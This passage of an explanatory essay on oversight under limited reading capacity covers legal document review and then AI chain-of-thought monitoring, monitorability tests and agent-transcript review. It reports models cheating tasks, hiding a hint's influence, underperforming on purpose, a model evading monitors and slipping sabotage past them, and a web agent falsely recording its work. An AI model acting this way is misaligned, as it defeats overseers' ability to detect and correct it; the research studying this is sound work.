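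More reading time would probably not have helped these lawyers directly. They could have ordered as many searches as they liked, but stopped because they thought they had finished. Limited reading capacity still shaped the searches. One search for every mention of a particular company returned over 5,000 documents. At the file's average length of perhaps 1,700 words, they would take about 600 hours to read. Searchers avoid such large results by requiring more words to appear together, but each added word makes the search miss more relevant documents. In one of Blair and Maron's illustrations, a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it, so the search finds 42% of the relevant documents on average. Requiring a second word, for which the chances are 50% and 60%, cuts this to 12.6% if the four chances are independent.

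The computer scientist Gerard Salton (1986) objected that the searchers could have found more by searching more broadly and accepting more irrelevant results. But someone would need time to read the extra documents. Reading the entire file would have taken about 4,800 hours, or five weeks for 24 people.

### Readers who disagree

Reading every document is also less reliable than it sounds. Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, the number of documents both mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one marks. If one reviewer marks four documents, another marks three, and two documents are on both lists, the overlap is two out of five, or 40%.

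When Verizon bought the telephone company MCI, it had to produce documents for the US Department of Justice. Researchers later asked two professional teams to review 5,000 of the documents again. Grossman and Cormack calculated that the teams' choices overlapped by 28% with each other and by only about 16% with the original production. In another study, the choices of pairs of information specialists overlapped by 42% to 49%. Even a single expert's judgments of the same documents at different times overlapped by only 60% to 81%, according to Cormack and Grossman, though Blair and Maron's lawyers were almost perfectly consistent.

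Much of this disagreement seems to be plain error, though some is about borderline cases. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They judged that 65% were relevant on any reasonable reading, 31% were relevant after checking the instructions, and only 4% were debatable. One reviewer, looking for messages about destroying documents, had rejected a two-line email whose writer expected to be "shredding" until 11am. The reviewer would hardly have needed more time to judge that email, but the tedium of reading thousands of others may have caused the mistake.

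### Letting a program rank the pile

Technology-assisted review combines human judgement with a program that decides what people read:

1. People read some of the documents and label each one responsive or not.
2. The program learns which features go with each label and scores the unread documents by how likely they are to be responsive.
3. Reviewers read from the top of the ranking. In the common version, continuous active learning, the program keeps learning from their decisions and re-ranks the rest.
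4. They stop when few responsive documents are still turning up. The unread remainder becomes the discard pile.
5. Someone reads a random sample of the discard pile to estimate how many responsive documents it contains. This is the elusion test.

Once a reviewer labels an email that calls an accident an "unfortunate situation", the program can look for others like it, so nobody has to guess that wording in advance.

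Grossman and Cormack compared technology-assisted review with full manual review, using 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron that had been part of a 2009 research exercise with mock legal requests. On five requests, two teams using technology-assisted review read an average of 1.9% of the collection and achieved 77% recall and 85% precision. Manual reviewers, who were law students and professionals, achieved 59% recall and 32% precision. Only the difference in precision was statistically significant.

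The figures for manual review are extrapolated from samples of about 7,000 documents per request. The comparison also covers only two of the eleven teams in the exercise, and Cormack had worked on one of them. It shows that a good machine-assisted process can match or beat exhaustive reading, not that most do. But the saving in reading time is hard to dispute. Cormack's team spent about 118 hours on four requests. Reading the whole collection once would have taken 5,100 hours at 22 seconds a document, the slower of the team's two reading speeds.

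### What a random sample can find

The elusion test relies on a small amount of probability. If a share *p* of the documents has some fault, each random draw misses it with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* draws include at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If none of the *n* sampled documents is responsive, the reader can still put an upper limit on *p*, the share of responsive documents in the pile. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The reader can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A sample of 1,500 with no responsive documents suggests a rate below 0.2%, but a pile of 4 million could still contain about 8,000 of them.

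| True rate | Cases expected in 1,500 draws | Chance of seeing at least one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 75 | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 15 | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 78% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 | 14% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 0.15% | About 3 million |

Reviewers can estimate how often a common fault occurs by reading a small sample. A sample of 1,500 documents is enough to estimate a 5% rate to within about one percentage point, and the precision is almost the same whether the collection holds 100,000 documents or 100 million. A fault that is ten times rarer needs a sample about ten times larger. The same applies to AI transcripts, such as the 481 million that Anthropic searched.

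*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, a professional association for discovery specialists, gives a worked example of an elusion test. Reviewers have read 1 million of 5 million documents and marked 250,000 as responsive. The other 4 million are the discard pile. A random sample of 2,000 documents from that pile contains 40 responsive ones, or 2%.

Responsive documents missed ≈ 4,000,000 × 40/2,000 = 80,000

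Recall ≈ 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%

Sampling error alone means the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 57,000 to 108,000, so recall could be between 70% and 81%. The 2% does not by itself show that recall was high. In the Blair and Maron illustration, only 1% of the unread documents were relevant, yet recall was 20%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers labelled the million documents correctly. In the ACEDS example, further samples show that 10% of the documents they accepted were not responsive and 40% of the 750,000 they rejected were responsive. Reviewers therefore found 225,000 responsive documents, rejected 300,000 by mistake and never read another 80,000, which gives a recall of 37%. These numbers are invented, and the article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But the article also cites a 2024 study in which an elusion-based method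 estimated recall at 91% and a fuller check found 55%. More reading capacity would reduce the number of unread documents, but it would not recover the 300,000 responsive documents that reviewers had read and rejected.

### Language models as reviewers

The law firm Redgrave ran into the same problem in 2026 when it compared a language model with a 24-person team using active learning. Both reviewed 45,004 Mallinckrodt documents for evidence about compliance with federal drug-marketing rules. An expert then labelled a random 1,000 without seeing either result and found 73 responsive. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, summarises the study, of which he was an author, on the website of the company that sells the tool. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

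| In the expert's sample of 1,000 | Language model | Team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged | 224 | 120 |
| Flagged and responsive | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive but missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Human hours for the whole review | 18 | 1,123 |

Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the team's own elusion test had reported 100% recall. The test found no responsive documents in the discard pile because the losses had happened elsewhere. According to Cormack and Grossman, the ranking software showed the reviewers 97% of the responsive documents, though it showed them three-quarters of the collection to do so. The reviewers then rejected about a third of those responsive documents. The limit was apparently their judgement, or their agreement with the expert, rather than how much they could read.

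Cormack and Grossman also argue that the comparison is uneven, because the team's documents had to pass a human check and the model's did not. If reviewers make the final decision on both sets of documents, recall is 60% for the model and 64% for the team's process. If software alone decides, recall is 88% for the model and 97% for the older ranking software, with far more documents flagged. They conclude that the two approaches are comparable, and that an older method trained on 2,000 human labels does about as well as the model. They invented that method, so both sides in this dispute have a stake in the outcome.

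The 18 hours also exclude the time people would need to check the documents the model flagged, which made up about 22% of the collection, or some 10,000 documents. Checking them all at roughly the team's pace would add 250 to 330 hours. The saving would still be large, but much smaller than if the review took only 18 hours.

When the expert later saw the model's reasons for flagging 151 documents he had rejected, he changed his mind about ten. If he was right the second time, his first pass had missed at least ten of 83 responsive documents. Cameron objects that nobody checked whether the model had corrected him or merely persuaded him, and that nobody tried to talk him out of the documents he had accepted.

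*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, compared the same tool with human coding of 1,600 documents from a real case. The tool achieved 89% recall and 85% precision on relevance, but had mixed results at sorting documents by legal issue. *Better Bill GPT*, by Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells legal software, tested models on checking legal invoices. The top models scored 81% on a measure that combines recall and precision, against 43% for the best group of people. Price may spread these tools faster than accuracy does. In Robinson's (2026) *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey puts GenAI review answers in lower per-document*, 18 of 23 respondents put language-model review in a lower price band per document than review by lawyers.

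### Why courts accepted machine review

Courts ask for a reasonable search, not a perfect one, and the evidence on human reviewers made it hard to insist on manual reading. In 2012 the American judge Andrew Peck approved computer-assisted review for appropriate cases, in a ruling that Decover's *Generative AI* quotes. Grossman and Cormack note that courts in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have also approved it.

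Judges could allow this partly because the opponent has a strong incentive to look for faults. The receiving side can notice an email that mentions a missing attachment, or obtain from someone else a document that the producing side should have handed over. Such checks used to require a very large budget. ACEDS recounts that IBM's general counsel, fighting an antitrust case, said he had given the lead outside lawyer an unlimited budget and the lawyer had exceeded it. AI may now make similar checks affordable for small firms.

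Opponents also bargain over how to test the review, and judges step in when the two sides cannot agree. In a 2018 case about chicken prices, Grossman, acting as a court-appointed special master, ordered random samples from three groups: 500 documents that reviewers had accepted, 500 they had rejected and 2,000 they had never read. Sampling all three catches human mistakes that an elusion test, which samples only the discard pile, misses. Judges in later lawsuits, one over Uber and one over insulin prices, rejected proposals for an elusion test alone and required the broader approach.

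In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) reported that no authority had yet declared language models reasonable for deciding which documents are responsive. That June, a federal court in California let LinkedIn use one, treating it as ordinary technology-assisted review. According to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), the court also refused the plaintiffs' demand for error rates and validation figures because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. Such a deficiency is hard for an opponent to identify. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study could not tell that searches of their own file had missed 80% of the relevant documents, and an outsider has even less information. WilmerHale advises parties who want such figures to negotiate for them before discovery begins.

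Another federal judge has since required more disclosure about an expert witness's work. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), the judge held that the prompts her team had used to select her documents were part of the basis for her opinions. The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts.

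## Long chains of thought

Many AI models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers have begun to use that text to oversee them. One run can produce hours of reading. As in large lawsuits, programs scan most of the text and people review what the programs flag. Longer chains are still generally easier to monitor, and the failures that are hardest to fix come from information missing from the text rather than from its length.

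### Why developers read the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect chains of thought to be informative. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the paper.

One reason is that any long enough series of steps in a language model's computation has to pass through the text it writes, much as someone multiplying two large numbers has to write down the partial results. To produce a token, the model passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through that token, which becomes part of the input for the next. Because models learn from human writing, people can usually follow this text.

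The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning from habit when they don't need to, including the parts that make them look bad. Some models wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so it puts little pressure on models to make their reasoning look acceptable.

Korbak and colleagues trusted a model's habit of writing out its reasoning less than its need to do so on hard tasks, since a model that learned about the monitoring might drop the habit. But some harmful actions take so little reasoning that a model wouldn't need to write it out. A model could also write down the innocent part of a calculation while the incriminating part stays in its internal activity.

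### How long it runs and who sees it

The length of a chain of thought depends on the task and on how much reasoning effort the developer or user selects. At 238 words a minute, a person would take about an hour to read a chain of 20,000 tokens, for example. In Desai and colleagues' software tasks, agents wrote enough in each run to take nearly eight hours to read, counting code and commands as well as reasoning.

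Ordinary users rarely see a model's full chain of thought, and several commercial services, including OpenAI's, show them a summary instead. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether developers should publish the full text. More readers might spot more problems, but if customers read the reasoning, the developer would come under pressure to train the model to produce reasoning that looks safe, which could make the text less informative. This drawback would remain even if everyone had time to read the full text.

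Researchers read some chains in full, for instance to find out whether a model failed a test because the test had a bug, but monitors read far more. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this takes significant computing power. For work inside the company, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job.

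### Testing what a monitor can learn

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces 13 evaluations comprising 24 test environments. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour. The property might be misconduct, such as cheating, or something harmless, such as using a hint.

Intervention tests change one thing in the model's situation, such as by adding a hint that points to a particular answer. Suppose the model picks that answer in 18 of 30 runs with the hint and in 6 of 30 without it. The hint then accounts for about 12 of the 18, and a good monitor should find signs of the hint's influence in the reasoning.

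Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. Experts list those ways, such as the theorems that could solve a mathematics problem, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used. In outcome-property tests, the monitor tries to predict a feature of the result from the model's reasoning or actions. Researchers choose features they can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats its checks.

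*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the score as a simple product:

monitorability = recall × specificity

Specificity is the share of innocent cases that the monitor correctly does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent ones has a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but scores zero, and one that flags cases at random with 50% probability scores 0.25.

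The rarity of misbehaviour affects how much is left for people to read, but not the monitor's score. Suppose the monitor that scored 0.72 examines 100,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. It flags 80 of those and 9,990 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged runs is bad. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the model can try again with little extra computing. A false alarm then uses some computing instead of someone's time.

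OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. It also found that monitors improved faster with more reasoning effort if they could read the chain of thought. Most of the leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though scores were very low on one test of whether models reason openly about pleasing the user.

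These tests are easier for a monitor than real oversight would be. In each test, researchers tell the monitor which single property to look for. The models may also recognise that they are being tested.

The scoring also needed correcting. Even when a hint has no effect, the hinted answer will appear more often by chance in about half of the comparisons, and the monitor is then penalized for missing an influence that never existed. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) uses 18 of each 30 runs to decide whether an effect is real and the other 12 to calculate the score. On one test, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a model's training. The correction showed that the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, so the monitor had little left to detect.

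### Why length helps a monitor

OpenAI found that monitorability generally rose as models reasoned for longer. A small model reasoning at length could roughly match a large one reasoning briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the small model this way takes more computing and gives up slight ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

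A long chain is useful because the model has done more of its work in writing, so a monitor has more to find. Filler presumably wouldn't have the same effect. OpenAI got a similar benefit by asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint. Monitors improved when they read the models' reasoning about these questions, particularly if the original chain had been short. They improved less when they could read only the replies, which suggests that these were less candid than the reasoning.

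Longer chains could in principle help a human overseer too, but they would take more time to read. Doubling the length of every chain roughly doubles a monitor's computing bill, but a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A person who spends an hour reading 20,000 tokens would need two hours for a chain twice as long. If people had to read everything, a developer would have to choose between chains long enough to be informative and chains short enough to read.

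### When people read the reasoning

People may judge a model's reasoning poorly even when they have time to read it. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 Americans ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and required them to consult an AI assistant on each one. One group saw only the assistant's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer.

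| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Average minutes for the whole study | 43 | 51 | 59 |

Seeing the full reasoning lowered people's scores, although the researchers had predicted that seeing any reasoning would raise them. All three groups thought they had answered about eight questions correctly, so the full reasoning did not make people more confident, and those who saw it apparently didn't notice that they had done worse.

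The researchers deliberately included questions that the AI got wrong, and on its own it scored five out of ten. People who saw only its answers or a summary scored more than one question higher than the AI, while those who read its full reasoning scored less than half a question higher.

The result for the full reasoning has an important weakness because it came from a different model. OpenAI's GPT-5 supplies only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full text. They chose questions on which the two models scored equally, but the models' styles and mistakes may still have differed. The other two groups both used GPT-5, so the comparison between them is more reliable. It found that summaries raised trust but did not change scores.

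More reading time would probably have helped only some of these people. About 10% of the full-reasoning group found the text a burden, and one participant asked the model to "dumb it down". But 35% mainly took their answers from the AI, and only 21% worked out an answer before comparing it with the model's reasoning. The summary group took 16 minutes longer than the answer-only group and scored no better, although some of that time went on extra rating questions. Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking people for their own reasoning before showing them the model's. A trained safety researcher looking for misconduct might read more critically than someone solving puzzles for pay.

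### What the text leaves out

The main rival explanation to limited reading capacity is that chains of thought can be unfaithful to a model's actual reasoning, which limits automated monitors as well as people. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues estimate that a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret a model. They argue that this trust is misplaced and describe several kinds of failure.

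The most serious problem is that a chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer. In one experiment, researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Given a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4, a model wrote out several steps of working, with some invented arithmetic, and arrived at 4. A careful reader might notice the bad arithmetic but would find no explanation for it in the working. Someone has to run the question again without the hint to discover its influence, as OpenAI's intervention tests do.

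Silent corrections are easier to catch. A model may calculate that the long side of a triangle is 16, then add up the perimeter using the correct length of 13 without mentioning the change. Anyone who checks the working can see the discrepancy, so more reading would help. On hard competition problems, models have also reached the right solution through steps that make no sense. More reading would expose those steps too, but only if the reader knew enough mathematics.

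Some omissions don't matter for oversight. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. They distinguish missing information from information that is present but illegible, and aim only to preserve what a monitor needs. This standard seems sensible, though it is harder to apply to harms nobody has thought to test for. In one incident that Anthropic found by searching 481 million transcripts, the reasoning text itself misled a monitor.

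### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Two studies from September 2026 tested whether a correct answer means the reasoning before it is sound. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three leading models to 79 hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a reasoning error. Most of these errors were harmless, such as a false step that the model later repaired, and only two undermined the argument for the answer.

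Eight AI monitors then looked for errors. Without the correct answer, they caught 62% of the flawed solutions on average and accepted 66% of the sound ones. With it, they caught 84% and accepted 76%. But almost all of the extra detections were solutions with wrong answers, which a monitor can reject by comparing two numbers. Of the 24 solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning, the monitors caught about half without the reference answer and 44% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

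The researchers next gave the monitors a false reference answer that matched the solution's own mistake. The share of flawed solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had earlier identified the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong, it now found no error. Stronger monitors were no less vulnerable to this. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions with no reference answer but 19% with the false one.

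A typical flawed solution had only ten to thirteen steps, and the monitors had all of them, so the amount of text was not their problem. They seem to have judged the argument largely by its conclusion, much as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study judged their search by the documents it returned.

Human reading capacity limited the study itself. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, and the researchers lacked the resources to have them read the rest. More hours of reading would have filled that gap but probably would not have settled every case. For solutions assessed both by physicists and in a separate debate between AI models, the two verdicts on whether the solution contained an error matched 79% of the time. When both assessments identified a first false step, it was the same step about half the time.

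Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided such disagreements by using artificial arithmetic problems whose working a program can check step by step. They trained small models on valid working for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. The share of correct answers that came with invalid working rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23.

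About half of the 750 had faults visible in the working alone, mostly because the program could not parse it. The faults in the other 384 showed only when the program compared the working with the problem. For example, a problem might ask for the number of organs in a manatee, which is the number of its salivary glands plus the number of another organ. If the number of salivary glands happens to equal the number of manatees in the marsh, a model that adds the manatees instead of the glands still gets the right total. A patient reader could catch this by checking the working against the problem, so extra reading time would help if it were spent that way.

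It would not help with another of their experiments, in which the researchers scrambled the words in the opening part of each training text, about a fifth of its tokens. Models trained on these texts answered as accurately as the normal ones, but their own working began with the same kind of gibberish and none of it passed the checks. Text can evidently help a model reach an answer without showing a reader how the model got there. These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, so the experiment shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

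### Whether models can control what they write

None of these failures required intent to deceive. A model that could shape its reasoning on purpose would be harder to oversee, because it could leave out exactly what a monitor was looking for. In March 2026 the evidence was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a standard test problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters or avoid certain words.

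The models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They often wrote that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them about a monitor improved their control only slightly. They also had less control when they reasoned for longer, which is another way length helps the monitor.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9% on this, up from 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. Following an instruction about lower-case letters does not show that a model can hide a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found no single relationship between control and monitorability across 12 models; the result depended on which instructions and monitorability tests were compared.

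But more direct tests of Astra also gave worrying results. When OpenAI's researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes a finding from the system card that merely mentioning a monitor can lead Astra to shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

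According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card reports that Astra is significantly less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths". Shorter reasoning therefore can't fully explain the difference, since Astra's output was generally less useful to a monitor even at the same length. A monitor that already reads everything can't compensate for this by reading more.

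The model's design may be part of the cause. Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model repeat internal steps before it writes each token. That would weaken the argument from necessity, since less of the reasoning would have to appear in the text. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* warns that some people have read too much into this, but also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

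OpenAI stresses that Astra evaded its monitors mostly when researchers instructed it to. It has seen no sign of the model hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence of better behaviour, and it may well be, but Astra is also less likely to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, so any monitor that relied on that text would have had less to flag.

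## Records of what agents did, and summaries of them

Besides its reasoning, an agent's transcript shows which pages the agent opened, what it typed and what came back. These details can expose a mistake that isn't mentioned in the chain of thought. Few people want to read all of this, so developers offer shorter versions. In Microsoft's experiments, a better display saved people a little time, but they still missed nearly half of the errors and, on average, stopped checking before their time ran out.

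### Checking a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how well people check an agent's work. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse actions that can't be undone. They can also read a step-by-step record with screenshots and a short summary of each group of steps.

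In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, because people tend to leave an agent working while they do something else.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

About half of the results were wrong, although a person could step in at any point. The researchers also marked generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

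In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the record that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart held only two. A glance at the cart would have revealed the error, but reading the record more slowly would not have helped, because the record was false.

The aquarium errors were easier to find in the record. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

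Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, and many opened it only if something in the final answer looked odd. Limited reading capacity probably explains some of the misses, but two participants read what they needed to and chose not to act on it. One noticed that the agent had taken its aquarium information from an unofficial website and said this rather defeated the point, but trusted it anyway. The other saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided, quite reasonably, that this was good enough.

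### Three ways to shorten the record

For the second study, the researchers designed three kinds of summary and wrote them by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary was a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification gave less detail about the agent's actions and listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had satisfied. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests.

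Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the answers were correct. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average minutes per task | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.7 |

Participants did best with the specification and took longest with it. However, each design had its own three tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. The times also include talking aloud and typing answers.

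Participants' comments about their mistakes are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's method looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A sensible plan can still go wrong in one step, and a flowchart shows the plan much better than it shows how well the agent carried out each step. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics experiment, AI monitors made the opposite mistake of judging the argument by its conclusion.

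The specification avoided some of this, but participants found it hard to follow without an account of what the agent had done. They went back to the full record eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. On average they liked the full record least of the four displays, but they ranked it best for checking an answer.

### A faster display that caught no more errors

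The final design attached the specification to the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking the symbol took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

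Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as effect sizes, which express a difference relative to how much individual results vary. The measure they use, Hedges' *g*, is

*g* = (average with new display − average with old display) / standard deviation × correction for small samples

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, a difference of 41 seconds. Individual times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size of −0.67, which the correction reduces to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

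| | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds taken when participants caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Seconds taken, all tasks | 233 | 221 | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

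The small gain in accuracy amounts to two verdicts, from 35 correct out of 48 with the old display to 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new one.

With only twelve participants, the study can establish little. Three of the four confidence intervals, which give the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, include zero. The fourth, for participants' confidence, only just excludes it, and the researchers calculated enough effects that one such result could be due to chance. Even if every verdict were independent, a detection rate of 13 out of 24 with each display would be compatible with the new display raising or lowering the rate by as much as 28 percentage points. The verdicts aren't independent, since each person gave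 eight. The time saving of 41 seconds covers only errors that someone caught, so it compares different errors for the two displays.

Studies of this size can reveal how people go wrong, but they can't show that better summaries generally fail to improve accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is concerning, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks caused it. The display ticked every requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even when the agent was wrong.

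More reading time would probably have made little difference. Participants who missed an error used an average of 252 of their 300 seconds with the old display and 234 with the new one. Most apparently stopped because they were satisfied. They tended to check whatever was easiest to be sure about, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed the error elsewhere. Many also redid part of the task themselves on the web. Several said they wouldn't bother to do this in ordinary life, so everyday checking is likely to be worse.

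### Approval fatigue and lost skills

Many agents stop during a task to ask for permission, and a user may answer dozens of these requests in an afternoon. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them.

It gives no approval rate, and a rate would be hard to interpret anyway. If 98% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 98% of them and a user who never looks approves 100%. The paper instead suggests that attention may be failing if people spend less and less time on each request while approving just as many, or if they spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. A more direct test is to plant known errors. If a company slips 20 bad requests in among 1,000 and a reviewer approves 15 of them, the company has evidence of a problem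 that months of approval rates would not have revealed. However, this kind of measurement is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results for other purposes.

Extra time would help a reviewer who has to rush, but it wouldn't relieve fatigue and could worsen it if sessions got longer. Most of the proposed remedies reduce the demand on people. An agent can act without permission within clear limits and ask only about decisions that require judgement. It can also finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together. Programs can check whatever doesn't need a person, and employers can schedule breaks and rotate staff. Employers can also choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work.

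The paper argues, more ambitiously, that overseeing AI gradually makes people worse at it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem in industrial control an irony of automation. Operators whose machines run well get little practice, so they are least prepared when something goes wrong and they must take over. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also relied too much on agents when working in a programming language they didn't know well.

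The evidence for long-term skill loss is weaker, and much of it comes from older kinds of automation, people's own accounts, or general use of AI. One study found less connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not measure whether a safety reviewer notices fewer faults after a year in the job. People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, although the paper argues that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. This difference makes adapting harder, but not impossible. Having reviewers regularly do the work without AI seems a sensible precaution in either case.

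If a developer trains an agent on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if no one intends this. If the Microsoft result about confidence holds up, summaries could then become more reassuring without becoming more useful for catching errors.

### Summaries of summaries

A company that monitors its customers' use of AI has far more material than any individual user does. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the method that Anthropic adopted when it first let Claude operate computers in October 2024. One difficulty was that some misuse is invisible in any single exchange. A request to click a button on a website could be a harmless test, or it could be one of thousands from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The method has four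 steps:

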